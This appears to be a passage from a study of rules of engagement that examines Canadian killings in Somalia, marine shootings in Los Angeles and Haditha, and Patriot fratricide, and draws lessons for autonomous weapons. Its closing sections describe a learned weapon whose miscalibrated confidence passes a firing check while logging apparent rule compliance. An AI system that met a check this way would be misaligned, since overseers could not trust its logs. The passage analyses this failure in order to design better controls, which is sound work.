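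Unlike the American rules for Somalia, these rules contained no examples. Captain McMillan, the naval officer who drafted them, had deliberately left examples out because he feared omitting some relevant situation. His decision bewildered the commission. His worry had some basis, since any list of examples is incomplete, but without a list each officer supplied his own examples. Mathieu, for instance, told soldiers that a person showed hostile intent by holding a weapon parallel to the ground. Major Kampman, whose squadron worked where many Somalis carried weapons, thought this definition was unworkable.

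The commission objected mainly that the text did not distinguish a hostile act from hostile intent, because it allowed deadly force against either. That criticism is only partly fair, as the American rules also permit self-defence against both. The rules had more serious gaps. They did not clearly require a graduated response, so they seemed to allow the same force against unarmed harassment as against an armed attack. They also gave no guidance on what to do when a threat ended, for example when an intruder turned and ran. The Canadians faced theft almost every night, yet McMillan testified that it had received little emphasis in the drafting.

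### "Between the skirt and the flip-flops"

By late January thieves were regularly getting through the wire at Belet Huen because there wasn't enough of it to enclose the camp properly. On January 28, 1993 Mathieu told his officers that soldiers could use deadly force on any Somali who had got into a compound or was making off with "Canadian kit", even an unarmed one. Touching the perimeter wire could count as a hostile act and start the escalation towards shooting.

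Several officers objected at once. Pommet and another major doubted that the direction was legal. Nobody had defined "Canadian kit", and some soldiers thought it included water bottles. Officers later narrowed it to critical equipment, but Mathieu conceded that it was unclear what counted as critical. The company commanders agreed among themselves not to shoot at children. Mathieu's instruction then changed to shooting "between the skirt and the flip-flops", meaning at the legs. This may have been an attempt at restraint, but soldiers train to aim at the centre of the body. The Somalia Commission of Inquiry thought that an order to wound could just as easily make them more willing to fire.

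Mathieu had no authority to do this. Only the Chief of the Defence Staff, Canada's most senior officer, could amend the rules, and a request had to reach him through Labbé. Mathieu left the text unchanged but interpreted some of its terms broadly, and he did not present his direction as an amendment. The rules treated an attack on Canadian property or relief supplies as a hostile act. If touching a wire counted as an attack and a jerrycan counted as relief supplies, a soldier could shoot a thief under the rules as written.

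Some witnesses said that on March 8 commanders withdrew the permission to shoot fleeing Somalis, but evidence from an incident in May suggested that not everyone had learned of the change.

### The night of March 4

On March 4 the officer in charge of the engineers' compound asked for help against thieves, and Captain Michel Rainville volunteered his reconnaissance platoon. The engineers offered him a light tower and a raised observation platform, either of which might have kept intruders away, but he refused both. According to the Somalia Commission of Inquiry, he had food and water placed in a trailer that Somalis could see from a path they used every day. He called this a deception plan that would attract thieves but not saboteurs, and so help the platoon tell the two apart. Several witnesses, including some of his own soldiers, called it bait.

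Members of the platoon disagreed about their rules of engagement. A sergeant believed he was allowed to shoot infiltrators even if he did not feel threatened. A master corporal thought soldiers were allowed to shoot saboteurs but not thieves.

At about 8 p.m. two Somalis walked along the wire and looked into the compound. Something frightened them and they ran. Rainville shouted at them to stop and called to his nearest detachment to "get them". The soldiers gave warnings in three languages, fired two warning shots and then fired at the men, wounding Abdi Hunde Bei Sabrie, who had a sheathed knife on his belt. Ahmed Afraraho Aruush kept running. The platoon's sniper, Corporal Klick, had him in his sights but held fire because he saw no threat to anyone in the patrol. Soon afterwards two soldiers in another detachment shot Aruush. He fell, and when he tried to get up they shot again and killed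 him.

A Canadian army doctor concluded that the wounds were consistent with Aruush being shot as he lay on the ground. An autopsy almost two months later found the wounds generally consistent with the soldiers' account but was not conclusive. Military police investigators concluded that the rules would not have allowed the shooting even if the patrol had been right about the situation. Courts-martial acquitted Rainville, and acquitted Mathieu in two separate trials.

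Unclear rules explain part of this. The police found evidence that members of the patrol believed they could use deadly force to stop an escape, which matches what Mathieu had said in January. A military lawyer, Lieutenant-Colonel Watkin, also thought they had acted in good faith. But unclear rules do not explain why Rainville set out food and turned down the lights. Klick, who was on the same patrol, saw that a man running away was no danger to him.

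Headquarters did not fix the rules after the shooting, although it had an obvious reason to. McMillan reviewed the rules he had written and found they needed no changes. Watkin recommended adding a graduated response, a duty to stop firing when a threat ends and a separate provision on property, but ten days later the deputy chief of staff declared the rules suitable. Labbé assured him that soldiers had practised them "hundreds of times", which most of the testimony contradicted. On May 23, less than a month before most of the battle group was home, Mathieu wrote in his notebook that there seemed to be some confusion about the rules on looters.

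### The killing of Shidane Arone

Major Anthony Seward commanded 2 Commando, which had its own compound at Belet Huen. On the morning of March 16 he told his platoon commanders he wanted infiltrators captured. By his own account he added, "Abuse them if you have to." He also said he wanted no gunfire. Captain Sox passed this on to his section commanders as an order to capture and abuse prisoners.

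That evening soldiers caught Shidane Arone, an unarmed 16-year-old, in an abandoned American compound next door. He did not resist, and they tied him up in a bunker. Master Corporal Clayton Matchee beat him there for most of the next three hours, and Private Kyle Brown took some part. Arone died around midnight. The command post was 84 feet away. Several soldiers saw the beating or heard screams, and one told the sergeant on duty, who did nothing.

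The Somalia Commission of Inquiry took these facts from court-martial records, because the Canadian government ended the commission's hearings before they covered the killing. Brown received five years in prison for manslaughter and torture. Matchee attempted suicide in custody, and a court found him unfit to stand trial. Seward eventually received three months in prison and dismissal for negligence. Sergeant Mark Boland, who had left Arone with Matchee and Brown, received a year in prison, and Sox was demoted one rank.

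No version of the rules of engagement permitted any of this. The rules governed when soldiers could use force against a threat, and Arone was a bound prisoner. The troops had separate instructions to treat captured thieves as prisoners of war. Seward admitted at his trial that nothing in his training or Canadian doctrine would permit an order to abuse anyone. The men below him understood this without legal advice. Boland and another section commander, Sergeant Lloyd, agreed not to pass the order on, and Lloyd told his soldiers he would jail anyone who touched a prisoner. A third sergeant also told his troops not to abuse anybody. But Boland later mentioned the order to Matchee.

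Other explanations fit better. Matchee had a reputation as a bully, and the army had promoted him despite doubts among his superiors in the platoon. The commission argued that commanders' failure to respond properly to the March 4 shooting "may have made possible" the killing twelve days later. Soldiers had seen earlier shootings, alleged beatings and trophy photographs of bound prisoners go unpunished. The argument is plausible, but the commission was right to be cautious because it had heard no witnesses on Arone's death. If it is correct, the confusion over the rules mattered indirectly, because commanders who treated a doubtful shooting as a success gave soldiers reason to think nobody would enforce the clearer rules.

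### Versions, definitions and fixed prohibitions

A machine would have handled the Canadian rules-of-engagement cards better in one respect than the soldiers in Belet Huen, who had no reason to compare theirs. It could compare two rule files word by word, detect that only one required proportionality, and operate under neither until someone with authority chose between them.

The comparison is less useful between countries, because their contingents may lawfully follow different rules under the same UN mandate. A single version number for the whole coalition would hide these differences. If a Canadian drone finds a target for an American gun, the system needs to determine whose rules apply to the shot. If it cannot, applying the stricter rule on each point would be a sensible default, though it could leave one contingent unable to defend another.

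Mathieu's direction shows that a check on authority would have to cover definitions as well as rules. A weapon that accepted amendments only from the Chief of the Defence Staff would have rejected a battalion commander's attempt to rewrite the rules. But it would probably have accepted a local setting that classified contact with the wire as an attack, because such a setting looks like ordinary configuration. Any change to a definition that lets the weapon fire at more people loosens the rules and needs the same approval as a change to the rules themselves.

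The sergeants kept Seward's order from their soldiers, but a network would send such an order to all fifty machines, with no one in between to decide that it was wrong, unless its designers had planned for that. Some prohibitions therefore have to be stored where new orders cannot change them, and roboticists have proposed ways of writing them into software. These should include bans on torturing detainees and on attacking anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Fragmentary Order 39 let troops fire on the crew of a technical without provocation, but it could not authorize them to fire on the same crew after the crew had climbed down with their hands up.

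The list of permanent prohibitions is probably short. Even after March 4, "Never shoot a man who is running away" could not be on it without an exception, because the law of war permits an attack on an enemy fighter who is retreating to fight again. The machine would also have to recognize when a permanent prohibition applies. Aruush fell and then tried to get up, and the machine would have to tell from camera images whether it was seeing a wounded man struggling to his feet or a fighter rising to shoot.

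## Los Angeles, 1992, and Haditha, 2005: combat training applied under stricter rules

The Canadians at Belet Huen had confusing rules and almost no practice in applying them. The US marines who went to Los Angeles in 1992 and to the Iraqi town of Haditha in 2005 had plenty of practice, but much of it was for a different kind of operation. The same unit, the 3rd Battalion of the 1st Marine Regiment, happened to serve in both places. In each, the rules were stricter than the rules for the battles the marines had trained for or fought, and some of them used force as they would have in battle. These cases give some support to Martins's argument that habit governs the decision to fire.

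### "Cover me"

Riots broke out in Los Angeles on April 29, 1992, after a jury acquitted four police officers accused of beating Rodney King, a black motorist. At least 54 people died. California deployed more than 10,000 troops of its National Guard, part-time soldiers who normally answer to the state's governor. The federal government added 2,000 soldiers and 1,500 marines. Many of the marines were veterans of the 1991 Gulf War, according to *1992*, an article by Daly (2020) in the Marine Corps magazine *Leatherneck*. The marines took a crash course in riot control the day before they entered the city.

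In Compton, a city in Los Angeles County, some of these marines went with two police officers to a house where a couple were fighting. As the officers reached the door, someone inside fired two rounds of birdshot through it and hit them. One officer shouted "Cover me!" and the marines fired more than two hundred bullets into the house. The officer had wanted them to aim at the house and be ready to shoot, but in Marine training the phrase meant firing to protect him. The couple's children were inside, but nobody in the house was hurt. *Lessons in Command and Control from the Los Angeles Riots* (Schnaubelt, 1997) takes the story from a book by Major General James Delk, who oversaw the National Guard's response.

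Delk adds that "cover me" meant the same to Army and National Guard soldiers as to the police. A planner looking for phrases that soldiers and civilians might understand differently could therefore have tried this one on an Army sergeant and found no problem. The marines immediately did what they had learned to do. An unfamiliar order might have made one of them ask what the officer meant, but everyone at the house thought they understood this one.

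Stricter wording in the rules of engagement might not have helped. Someone had just shot two policemen, which was a hostile act under any definition, so the marines could use some force. Their mistake was how much they used and where they aimed it. At a house in Compton, they needed to see whom they might hit. Riflemen on a battlefield often fire at a position without needing to see that, to keep the enemy's heads down while a comrade moves.

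Delk writes in *Military Operations in Los Angeles, 1992* that the National Guard fired only about 20 rounds in the whole operation. Most Guard soldiers went out before armourers could fit the lock plates that stop an M-16 rifle from firing automatically. When a gang member tried a second time to run some soldiers down with a car, they fired about ten rounds at the tyres before they shot him dead. Few Guard soldiers had practised riot control in the past year, so the marines' lack of such training cannot by itself explain the volley in Compton. Delk credits the Guard's restraint to young sergeants who were used to making their own decisions. However, he had commanded these troops, and he mentions no case in which they faced a shotgun blast through a door.

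Schnaubelt writes that planners designed the troops' riot training for organized protests like those of the Vietnam years, so soldiers spent hours practicing "stomp and drag" formations for pushing back a crowd. In Los Angeles they instead faced looting across hundreds of square miles. They almost never used the formations, and an hour spent comparing commands with the Compton police would have been more useful.

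### The National Guard changes commanders

At first the Guard worked for the governor. Schnaubelt, then an intelligence officer in one of its brigades, describes a loose system in which a battalion commander and the local police commander agreed on what the troops would do, reported it to headquarters, and took no reply as consent. The Guard approved virtually every police request.

At 6 p.m. on May 1, President George H. W. Bush announced that he was taking the Guard into federal service, which put it under a joint task force led by Major General Marvin Covault. The Guard's operations cell did not realize it had a new commander and went on approving missions until the next morning. Once the task force took over, it approved only about 20 per cent of police requests.

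Schnaubelt argues that the president's order to restore law and order allowed the task force to do police work, despite the Posse Comitatus Act, an 1878 law that restricts the use of federal troops for policing. Many people blamed the act for the refusals, but Covault had concluded that policing was not part of his mission. His headquarters decided whether each request was a military or a law-enforcement task, a test that William Webster, a former FBI director who led an inquiry into the riots, called "nebulous". The 20 per cent figure comes from a briefing by the Guard, which resented the takeover, and the riots were mostly over by then. But the police still wanted help, and the same soldiers on the same streets were now refusing most of their requests.

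The new procedure was also slow, usually taking six to eight hours to produce an answer. A request for a squad had to name the street corner, and moving the squad across the road needed fresh approval. Approved missions also lapsed unless headquarters renewed them each day, and several units dropped missions that had been renewed because the news had not reached them. Expiry is a cautious default for permission to shoot, but it was a nuisance when the task was guarding a shopping centre.

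On May 7 and 8, a group of Guard and police officers wrote down what the troops could do under each kind of authority. Their table listed 15 suitable tasks, such as escorting emergency equipment, running traffic checkpoints and dispersing crowds. Troops could do all 15 under state command, or under federal orders to "restore" law and order. Under federal orders to "preserve" it, they could do only four, three of them apparently in reduced form. The table ruled out hostage negotiation and searches for evidence in every case. Software could apply a table like this far more easily than Covault's test. It would still need correct information about which authority was in force, and the Guard's own operations cell had been wrong about that for a night.

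The troops also had arming orders, an attachment to the rules of engagement that set six levels of rifle readiness. At the lowest, the soldier carried the rifle slung on the shoulder, with an empty chamber and the magazine in a pouch. At the highest, the soldier held it across the chest with the bayonet fixed, a magazine in the weapon and a round in the chamber. In practice nobody fixed bayonets, which were useless in a riot and dangerous to nearby soldiers. Covault ordered everyone to stay at the lowest level unless they faced an immediate, specific threat.

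Most Guard soldiers kept a magazine in the rifle anyway, which belonged to the fifth level. Their officers let them, despite repeated reminders from headquarters. The officers would rather risk an accidental or unjustified shot than lose a soldier who was still loading. Geraghty had made the opposite choice in Beirut. A scale like this suits a machine because each level is a physical state that a computer can set and a commander can check from a distance. A machine would also have obeyed Covault. Whether that would have been better depends on who was right about the danger, and the soldiers on the street may have been better placed to judge it.

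### From Fallujah to Haditha

When the battalion's Kilo Company arrived in Haditha thirteen years later, it had already fought a much harder battle. In November 2004 it had helped retake Fallujah from insurgents. Commanders authorized air and artillery strikes more freely than in the first battle for the city that spring, according to an article collected in the U.S. Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines in Iraq, 2004-2008*. The battle lasted four weeks, and Kilo Company took heavy casualties going from house to house. Most civilians had left before the battle, so anyone still indoors was likely to be an enemy. Throwing a grenade into a room before entering it protected the marines, with little risk of killing civilians.

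The company expected more of the same in Haditha. One marine said in *Rules of Engagement*, a 2008 PBS documentary, that "we were all amped up". But most of the insurgents had slipped away before the marines came, and another marine remembers hearing only crickets. For three weeks the company found hidden bombs and weapons but hardly any fighters, though it searched hundreds of homes.

The people of Haditha had worked out a method for getting through searches, which Khalid Salman Rasif, a lawyer who sat on the city council, described in The New Yorker Radio Hour's *From In the Dark*. A family put the old people, women and children in a back room, and the men went out to speak to the marines, in English if they could. This was sensible when the marines had come to search. But marines who attacked the house as they had in Fallujah would fight their way to a back room and hear people moving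 inside.

### November 19, 2005

At about 7:15 a.m. a roadside bomb destroyed the last of four vehicles in a convoy led by Staff Sergeant Frank Wuterich. It killed Lance Corporal Miguel Terrazas and wounded two other marines.

A white car carrying a driver and four students to college had stopped nearby. Marines shot all five men. Wuterich said they had ignored commands and started to run. Sergeant Sanick Dela Cruz, who testified in return for immunity, said they were standing still, some with their hands interlocked, and that Wuterich alone had shot them. A forensic expert concluded that at least two people had shot the men, which undermines Dela Cruz's account but doesn't prove Wuterich's. The men had no weapons or explosives. One speaker in the documentary says the rules then allowed marines to shoot men of military age who fled a bomb attack. If so, running away counted as a sign of guilt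 under those rules, as it had for some of the soldiers in Somalia.

Lieutenant William Kallop, the platoon commander, arrived with reinforcements. He thought insurgents were firing from a house to the south, and he ordered Wuterich to "clear south". Wuterich took three men: Corporal Hector Salinas, Lance Corporal Stephen Tatum and Private First Class Humberto Mendoza. Wuterich said he told them something like "shoot first and ask questions later". Tatum testified that Wuterich told him to treat the house as hostile, according to the Associated Press (2012). Tatum took this to mean that armed people were inside and that he could attack without identifying a target.

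In the first house the marines threw grenades into rooms and fired into the smoke and dust. Three men, two women and a child died. Someone then shouted that a person was running away, and the marines went to a neighbouring house. Mendoza shot the man who opened the front door, and later confirmed at a hearing that he had seen the man's hands and that the man was unarmed. Two women and six children were in the back bedroom. Marines shot all of them except 13-year-old Safa Younes, who survived by pretending to be dead.

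Nobody has established what the marines could see in that bedroom. Tatum told the court that he heard Wuterich's rifle, ran to help, and fired at silhouettes in the dark, which the Associated Press summarized as "some big, some small." Wuterich said he did not remember firing. But Tatum had given investigators a different account in 2006, according to the BBC's *Two US marines implicated in killing family in notorious Iraq war shooting*. He said in one statement that he had recognized women and children before he shot them, and in another he said of one child, "Knowing it was a kid, I still shot him." His lawyers argued that investigators had obtained these statements under duress, and Reason's *The Military Tried to Hide Evidence of a Massacre* (2024) notes that he later denied making the remark about the child.

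Mendoza's accounts also differ. He first said he had opened the bedroom door, seen only women and children, and shut it again. The BBC found a recording from Wuterich's trial in which Mendoza said he had walked about eight feet into the room. Michael Maloney, a forensic expert who examined the house for the Naval Criminal Investigative Service in 2006, believes Mendoza and Tatum were the two who fired. Mendoza did not reply to the BBC, and prosecutors never charged him.

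About three hours after the bomb, Wuterich and Lance Corporal Justin Sharratt killed four brothers in another house. Sharratt said one of them had pointed an AK-47 at him. Relatives said the marines had led the men inside and executed them, but the pattern of bullet holes suggested the men had been moving.

Other squads from the company fought battles in Haditha on the morning of November 19. One squad fought insurgents inside a house from five or six feet away, and a marine who was there compared the day to Fallujah. At least nine marines were wounded by nightfall. But the fighters were not in the two houses that Wuterich's team attacked. Tatum testified that the team found no insurgents or weapons there.

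The usual count of Iraqi dead is 24, though reports differ on whether six or seven were children. Mother Jones' *An Atrocity of War Goes Unpunished* (2025) says that reporters for the podcast *In the Dark* found a previously unreported killing from the same day, which would bring the total to 25.

### Can a house be hostile?

At Wuterich's court-martial in January 2012, two prosecution witnesses gave the jury different versions of the rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Platoon commander says he gave order to ‘clear’ Iraqi house* summarizes both. Kallop said that because insurgents were firing from the house, marines could deem it hostile. He said they could then use any amount of firepower, including tanks and aircraft, and did not have to risk their lives by first checking whether each person inside was a combatant. Major Kathryn Navin, a Marine lawyer who had lectured marines on the rules before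 they deployed, said that nobody could declare a house hostile without knowing that the people in it had committed a hostile act or shown hostile intent.

Kallop and Navin disagreed less about what counts as a hostile act than their statements suggest. Kallop believed that someone in the house had fired, which would also be a hostile act under Navin's test. They differed more on what force that act justified. Kallop treated one gunman's act as justifying force against everyone in the house. But a family does not become part of a declared hostile force by being at home. A building that fighters are using can be a lawful target, though the attackers must still weigh the harm to civilians inside it.

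Kallop's version makes practical sense, because a marine who pauses in a doorway to study faces may die if a gunman is waiting. It suited Fallujah, where nearly everyone in a defended house was a defender, so an officer could assume that the people in a hostile house were hostile too. That assumption did not hold in Haditha, but the shorthand of calling a house hostile made this easy to miss.

The defence gave examples of training in which marines had treated whole houses as hostile. Kallop said that neither the training in California nor the briefings in Iraq had required marines to identify individuals in a hostile structure. If he and Navin both remembered correctly, the same troops learned different rules in lectures and on the practice range. Colonel John Ewers, a Marine lawyer involved in the early investigation, said it was "a cop-out" to call marines too blunt an instrument for the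 job, because every marine learns to tell civilians from insurgents.

Kallop testified that he told Wuterich to "clear south" and never said the house was hostile. Wuterich supplied the rest when he briefed his team. The squad had entered many homes in the previous weeks, but Kallop said this was the first time it had done so after an attack, and he expected something "more elevated and more hostile". As with "cover me" in Compton, the order used ordinary words, and the people who heard it decided what kind of force it called for.

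The case for attacking the second house was weaker still. The marines went there because they thought someone had run to it. Wuterich had indicated in a television interview that he might already have seen dead women and children in the first house. His lawyers argued that a squad leader must keep pursuing a threat even after discovering such deaths. Bing West, a retired marine who writes about war, disagreed, saying that attacking troops who have lost nobody should stop when they see women and children.

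### What the commanders and the courts did

The day after the killings, the Marine Corps announced that a roadside bomb had killed 15 Iraqi civilians. The press officer who wrote the announcement said he had assumed insurgents were to blame. Lieutenant Colonel Jeffrey Chessani, the battalion commander, knew that night that his own men had killed civilians, but he did not request an investigation. Nobody in the chain of command recommended one until a *Time* reporter began asking questions in January 2006.

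Army Major General Eldon Bargewell then spent about three months investigating how the marines' commanders had behaved. According to White's *Haditha massacre report criticizes Marines’ leaders*, his 104-page report found no specific cover-up, but found that commanders had ignored obvious signs of serious misconduct and had tended to see civilian deaths, even many at once, "as routine". Editor & Publisher's *Wash Post Gets Scathing Military Report on Haditha Massacre* quotes his view that officers' statements, taken together, suggested that Iraqi deaths were "just the cost of doing business". Chessani had refused to investigate, saying "My marines are not murderers".

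These attitudes may have influenced the marines before the bomb went off, as Bargewell feared. They also made it harder to correct mistakes afterwards, because if a method of clearing houses kills a family and headquarters attributes the deaths to enemy action, nobody learns that the method is unsuitable. Kallop testified that his unit did not even write an after-action report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Marines balked at Haditha inquiry*.

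Prosecutors charged four enlisted marines with murder and four officers with failing to report or investigate the deaths properly. Six of the eight had their charges dropped, and a court-martial acquitted one officer. Wuterich, the last defendant, accepted a plea bargain during his trial. He admitted one count of negligent dereliction of duty, and the prosecution dropped the manslaughter charges. The Los Angeles Times' *Marine gets no jail time in killing of 24 Iraqi civilians* reports that the judge had meant to recommend 90 days in jail, the most he could give, but the bargain ruled out any jail time. He recommended reducing Wuterich to private. No court convicted anyone of the killings. The jury never reached a verdict, so it didn't have to choose between Kallop's rule and Navin's.

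### Training, unclear rules or revenge

Lieutenant Colonel Paul Ware, the officer who reviewed the evidence against Tatum before trial, made the best case that training was to blame. He wrote that Tatum's experience and training in clearing rooms "took over", so that by the time Tatum could recognize children, "his body had already acted" (Associated Press, 2007). He concluded that Tatum had not acted out of revenge. Tatum's statement to investigators fits this account. He told them he was trained to fire two shots to the chest and two to the head, and said, "I followed my training".

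Ware had a strong view on this. In the Sharratt case he warned that the prosecution might make a marine "hesitate at the critical moment when facing the enemy" (Los Angeles Times, *Marine may be cleared*). Wuterich explained his order to the court in nearly the same words, saying he had wanted his men not to "hesitate in the face of the enemy" (Rath, 2012, *Marine to Serve No Time in Haditha War-Crimes Case*). Combat training sets out to remove hesitation, for good reason, but a marine who hesitates might also notice that a silhouette is too small to be a man.

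Several facts count against the training explanation. Wuterich had not fought in Fallujah, had never been under fire before that morning and had never cleared a house in combat, so his order could not have been a habit he formed in Fallujah. He may have picked up the method from Fallujah veterans like Tatum and Sharratt, or from drills in California, but that is a guess. The squad had also searched many houses without killing the people in them. The attack on the two houses lasted about 45 minutes, with a walk between them, far longer than the second or two that a reflex lasts.

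The evidence for revenge is suggestive but weak. A sergeant testified that Wuterich had once said that if anyone attacked the squad, "we're going to kill everyone in sight", but another marine called that sergeant a habitual liar. Rasif heard marines shouting hysterically after the bomb. Congressman John Murtha, a former marine, said publicly that the troops had killed "in cold blood", but he relied on unnamed military sources. The men had just seen a friend torn apart, so grief and anger would be unsurprising and could have been present alongside the other factors.

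Each explanation probably accounts for part of what happened that day. Training explains the grenades and blind firing in the first house fairly well, and Kallop's version of the rules explains why nobody thought it necessary to look first. Both explanations fit the second house less well, since at least one of the marines may have known by then what they had done in the first. If Tatum's disputed 2006 statements are true, he saw the children and shot them anyway, and training can explain at most how he fired.

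### Testing a learned response under new rules

These cases bear on any autonomous weapon whose behaviour comes from machine learning. Such a weapon learns a *policy*, which is a mapping from what it senses to what it does. Training adjusts the millions or billions of numbers that make up the policy, but rewriting the rules of engagement changes none of them. The conclusions below about machines are inferences from human cases.

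Suppose engineers train a robot to clear buildings in a simulated Fallujah. They reward it for speed and survival and penalize it for shooting civilians, but the simulation contains almost no civilians, so the penalty rarely applies. The robot learns to fire at shapes that move behind doors. The army then sends it to a town like Haditha with a new rule that it must identify a person as a fighter before firing at them.

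If the rule exists only in the operators' handbook, the robot will behave as before. A better design would put the rule in a separate program that blocks the gun unless the robot calculates at least, say, a 95 per cent probability that the target is a fighter. That would help only if the probability were accurate. The robot learned to recognize fighters in a city where nearly everyone was one, so it might report 98 per cent for a child standing on a bed. The program would then allow the shot, and the log would record that the robot had followed the rule.

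The engineers therefore have to retest the whole system under the new rule, in the kind of place where it will apply, and retrain it if it fails. This is in addition to any legal review that a modified weapon needs. The simulated houses should have families in the back rooms, and the tests should include events that might bring back the old behaviour. Wuterich's squad had completed many routine searches and would have passed a test made up of them. The killing began after an explosion, an order to clear and reports of gunfire, so a test without such events would have missed the problem. The riot drills in Los Angeles show the risk of testing for the wrong emergency.

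Tatum testified that the only sign of a hostile act in the bedroom was that Wuterich was firing. Several robots that treated one another's shots as evidence of a threat could turn one false alarm into a massacre within seconds. Engineers should therefore also test what each robot does when another one nearby fires at nothing.

Before a machine works with a new partner, such as a police force or an allied army, someone should also review the commands with both sides to make sure that "aim at the house" and "fire at the house" can't be confused. A system that takes spoken orders should ask which is meant when a phrase could mean either. Asking would have delayed the response to the wounded officer in Compton by a second or two, and in some cases even a second may be too long.

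A machine could also apply West's advice. If it attacks a building that someone labelled hostile and finds dead children and no weapons, the label was probably wrong, and the next one may be too. The machine should then stop attacking based on such labels and ask a human before it enters another house, while keeping whatever authority it has to defend the people with it. It can do this by comparing what it found with what the label implied, without understanding grief or guilt.

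Retraining can also cause problems. When Kilo Company returned to Iraq in 2007, one marine described "ROE class after ROE class" and said he found it hard to shift to winning over the population. Another said that marines now hesitated and that this was "not a bad thing". Others worried that fear of an investigation would make them wait too long. A retrained weapon could also become too slow to fire, so testers should check that it still fires when someone is shooting from the house.

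The comparison between marines and trained models fails in several places. If revenge was the main cause of the killings, engineers can learn little from Haditha, because a model does not lose a friend to a roadside bomb. Software is also far easier to test. Engineers can run a policy through a simulation of the morning of November 19 a thousand times overnight, with different families in the back room, which nobody could do with Kilo Company. They can also restore the old version if retraining makes the policy worse. Finally, human habits fade when people stop practising them, while a stored model's parameters stay the same until someone changes them.

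But Marines learn much more than how to clear rooms. They grew up in families, and most of them had heard a lawyer like Navin explain the rules. Mendoza first said that he opened a door, saw women and children, and closed it. His later testimony casts doubt on that, but even a false story would show that he knew what he should have done. A robot trained only in a simulated Fallujah would have no such knowledge to weigh against its training unless its designers had supplied it.

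## Patriot air defence in Iraq, 2003: orders turned into machine settings

For decades, air-defence crews have changed machine settings to match their orders. The best-documented example is Patriot, a US Army system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and other missiles. It shot down two friendly jets during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In the second case, the missiles launched after a commander gave the order to ready the launchers.

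### From a word on the radio to a setting

Air defence crews operate under one of three weapons control statuses, which set when they may fire. Under *free*, a crew may fire at any aircraft it has not identified as friendly. Under *tight*, it may fire only at aircraft it has identified as hostile. Under *hold*, it may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. A change from free to tight therefore affects only unidentified aircraft, which the crew may no longer fire at.

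The effect of a tight status depends on how the system classifies aircraft. Patriot's computer classifies objects on its radar by their flight profile and other characteristics. The possible classes include anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, and ballistic missiles. The system also sends out an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. If the criteria for a hostile object are too broad, a tight status gives friendly pilots little protection.

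A separate setting controls the operator's role in firing. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), an officer at the console identifies the target and decides whether to engage, and an assistant fires the missile. In automatic mode, both become monitors. The launchers also have their own status, and on standby they cannot fire in either mode.

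Suppose headquarters orders a battery to stop firing at unidentified aircraft but to keep defending itself against missiles. In outline, the crew has to do the following:

1. Establish who issued the order, when it takes effect, and which types of target it covers.
2. Put the launchers on standby if the other changes will take time, provided the battery can afford to be defenceless meanwhile.
3. Check the criteria that make an object hostile, and load the current IFF codes.
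4. Set the engagement mode for each type of target, since a battery can be in automatic mode for ballistic missiles.
5. Review the objects already on the screen, whose labels may date from the old criteria, and stop any engagement that the new order forbids.
6. Return the launchers to ready and report the resulting settings to headquarters.

The launchers come last because making them ready puts every other setting into effect. A crew that understands the order perfectly but skips step 4 may still have a weapon that does not operate as ordered.

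After the invasion, an information paper from the U.S. Army's air-defence school, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), listed soldiers' general knowledge of Patriot's initialization data as "minimal". Crews load these values when they set up the system, but according to the paper, many soldiers did not know where the values came from or how they affected the air battle.

### A missile defence among friendly aircraft

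Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit, but Patriot works lower down, among aircraft. Hawley writes that when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi ballistic missiles came in too fast for Patriot crews to manage each step of firing at them. The crews reportedly had near misses with friendly aircraft but shot none down, and the Army left the war trusting the automatic mode.

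In 2003 Patriot's task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, though it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. The board judged the missile defence a substantial success because Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas and none did any damage. But the board called the operating protocol "largely automatic" and found it poorly suited to airspace where coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

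American Patriots made only 11 engagements in the whole campaign, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were fatal mistakes against friendly aircraft. Over 41,000 sorties, that is about one mistake in 20,000. When real targets are so rare, even a very low error rate makes a large share of the alarms false. An operator who has learned that the system is nearly always right about aircraft may wrongly assume that it is nearly always right when it reports a missile.

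### The Tornado, March 22

Shortly before midnight GMT on March 22, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, got no answer and fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

The fullest public account is a summary of the British board of inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). It covers most of the chain from order to shot:

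- *Classification.* Programmers had based the criteria for an anti-radiation missile on the many types available worldwide. The descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.
- *Orders.* The rules of engagement let the battery fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, and the crew complied with them. The inquiry criticized the rules for not being robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.
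- *Communications.* The battery's own equipment was still on its way from the United States. It reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
- *Codes.* The battery could send the encrypted IFF challenge, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. The missing data link may have been the reason.

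According to the summary, the crew "launched the missile" and had about a minute to decide, which suggests that a person approved the shot. The summary does not give the engagement mode, however, and Hawley's account implies that Patriot units were using automatic mode at the time. In either case, the crew had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

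US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, as the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported. Central Command blamed a failure in the Tornado's IFF transponder. The British inquiry agreed that the transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display, but treated it as one of several factors. The British view is more convincing because the battery relied on IFF replies to avoid firing on friendly aircraft, and the Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted IFF had performed poorly in many exercises.

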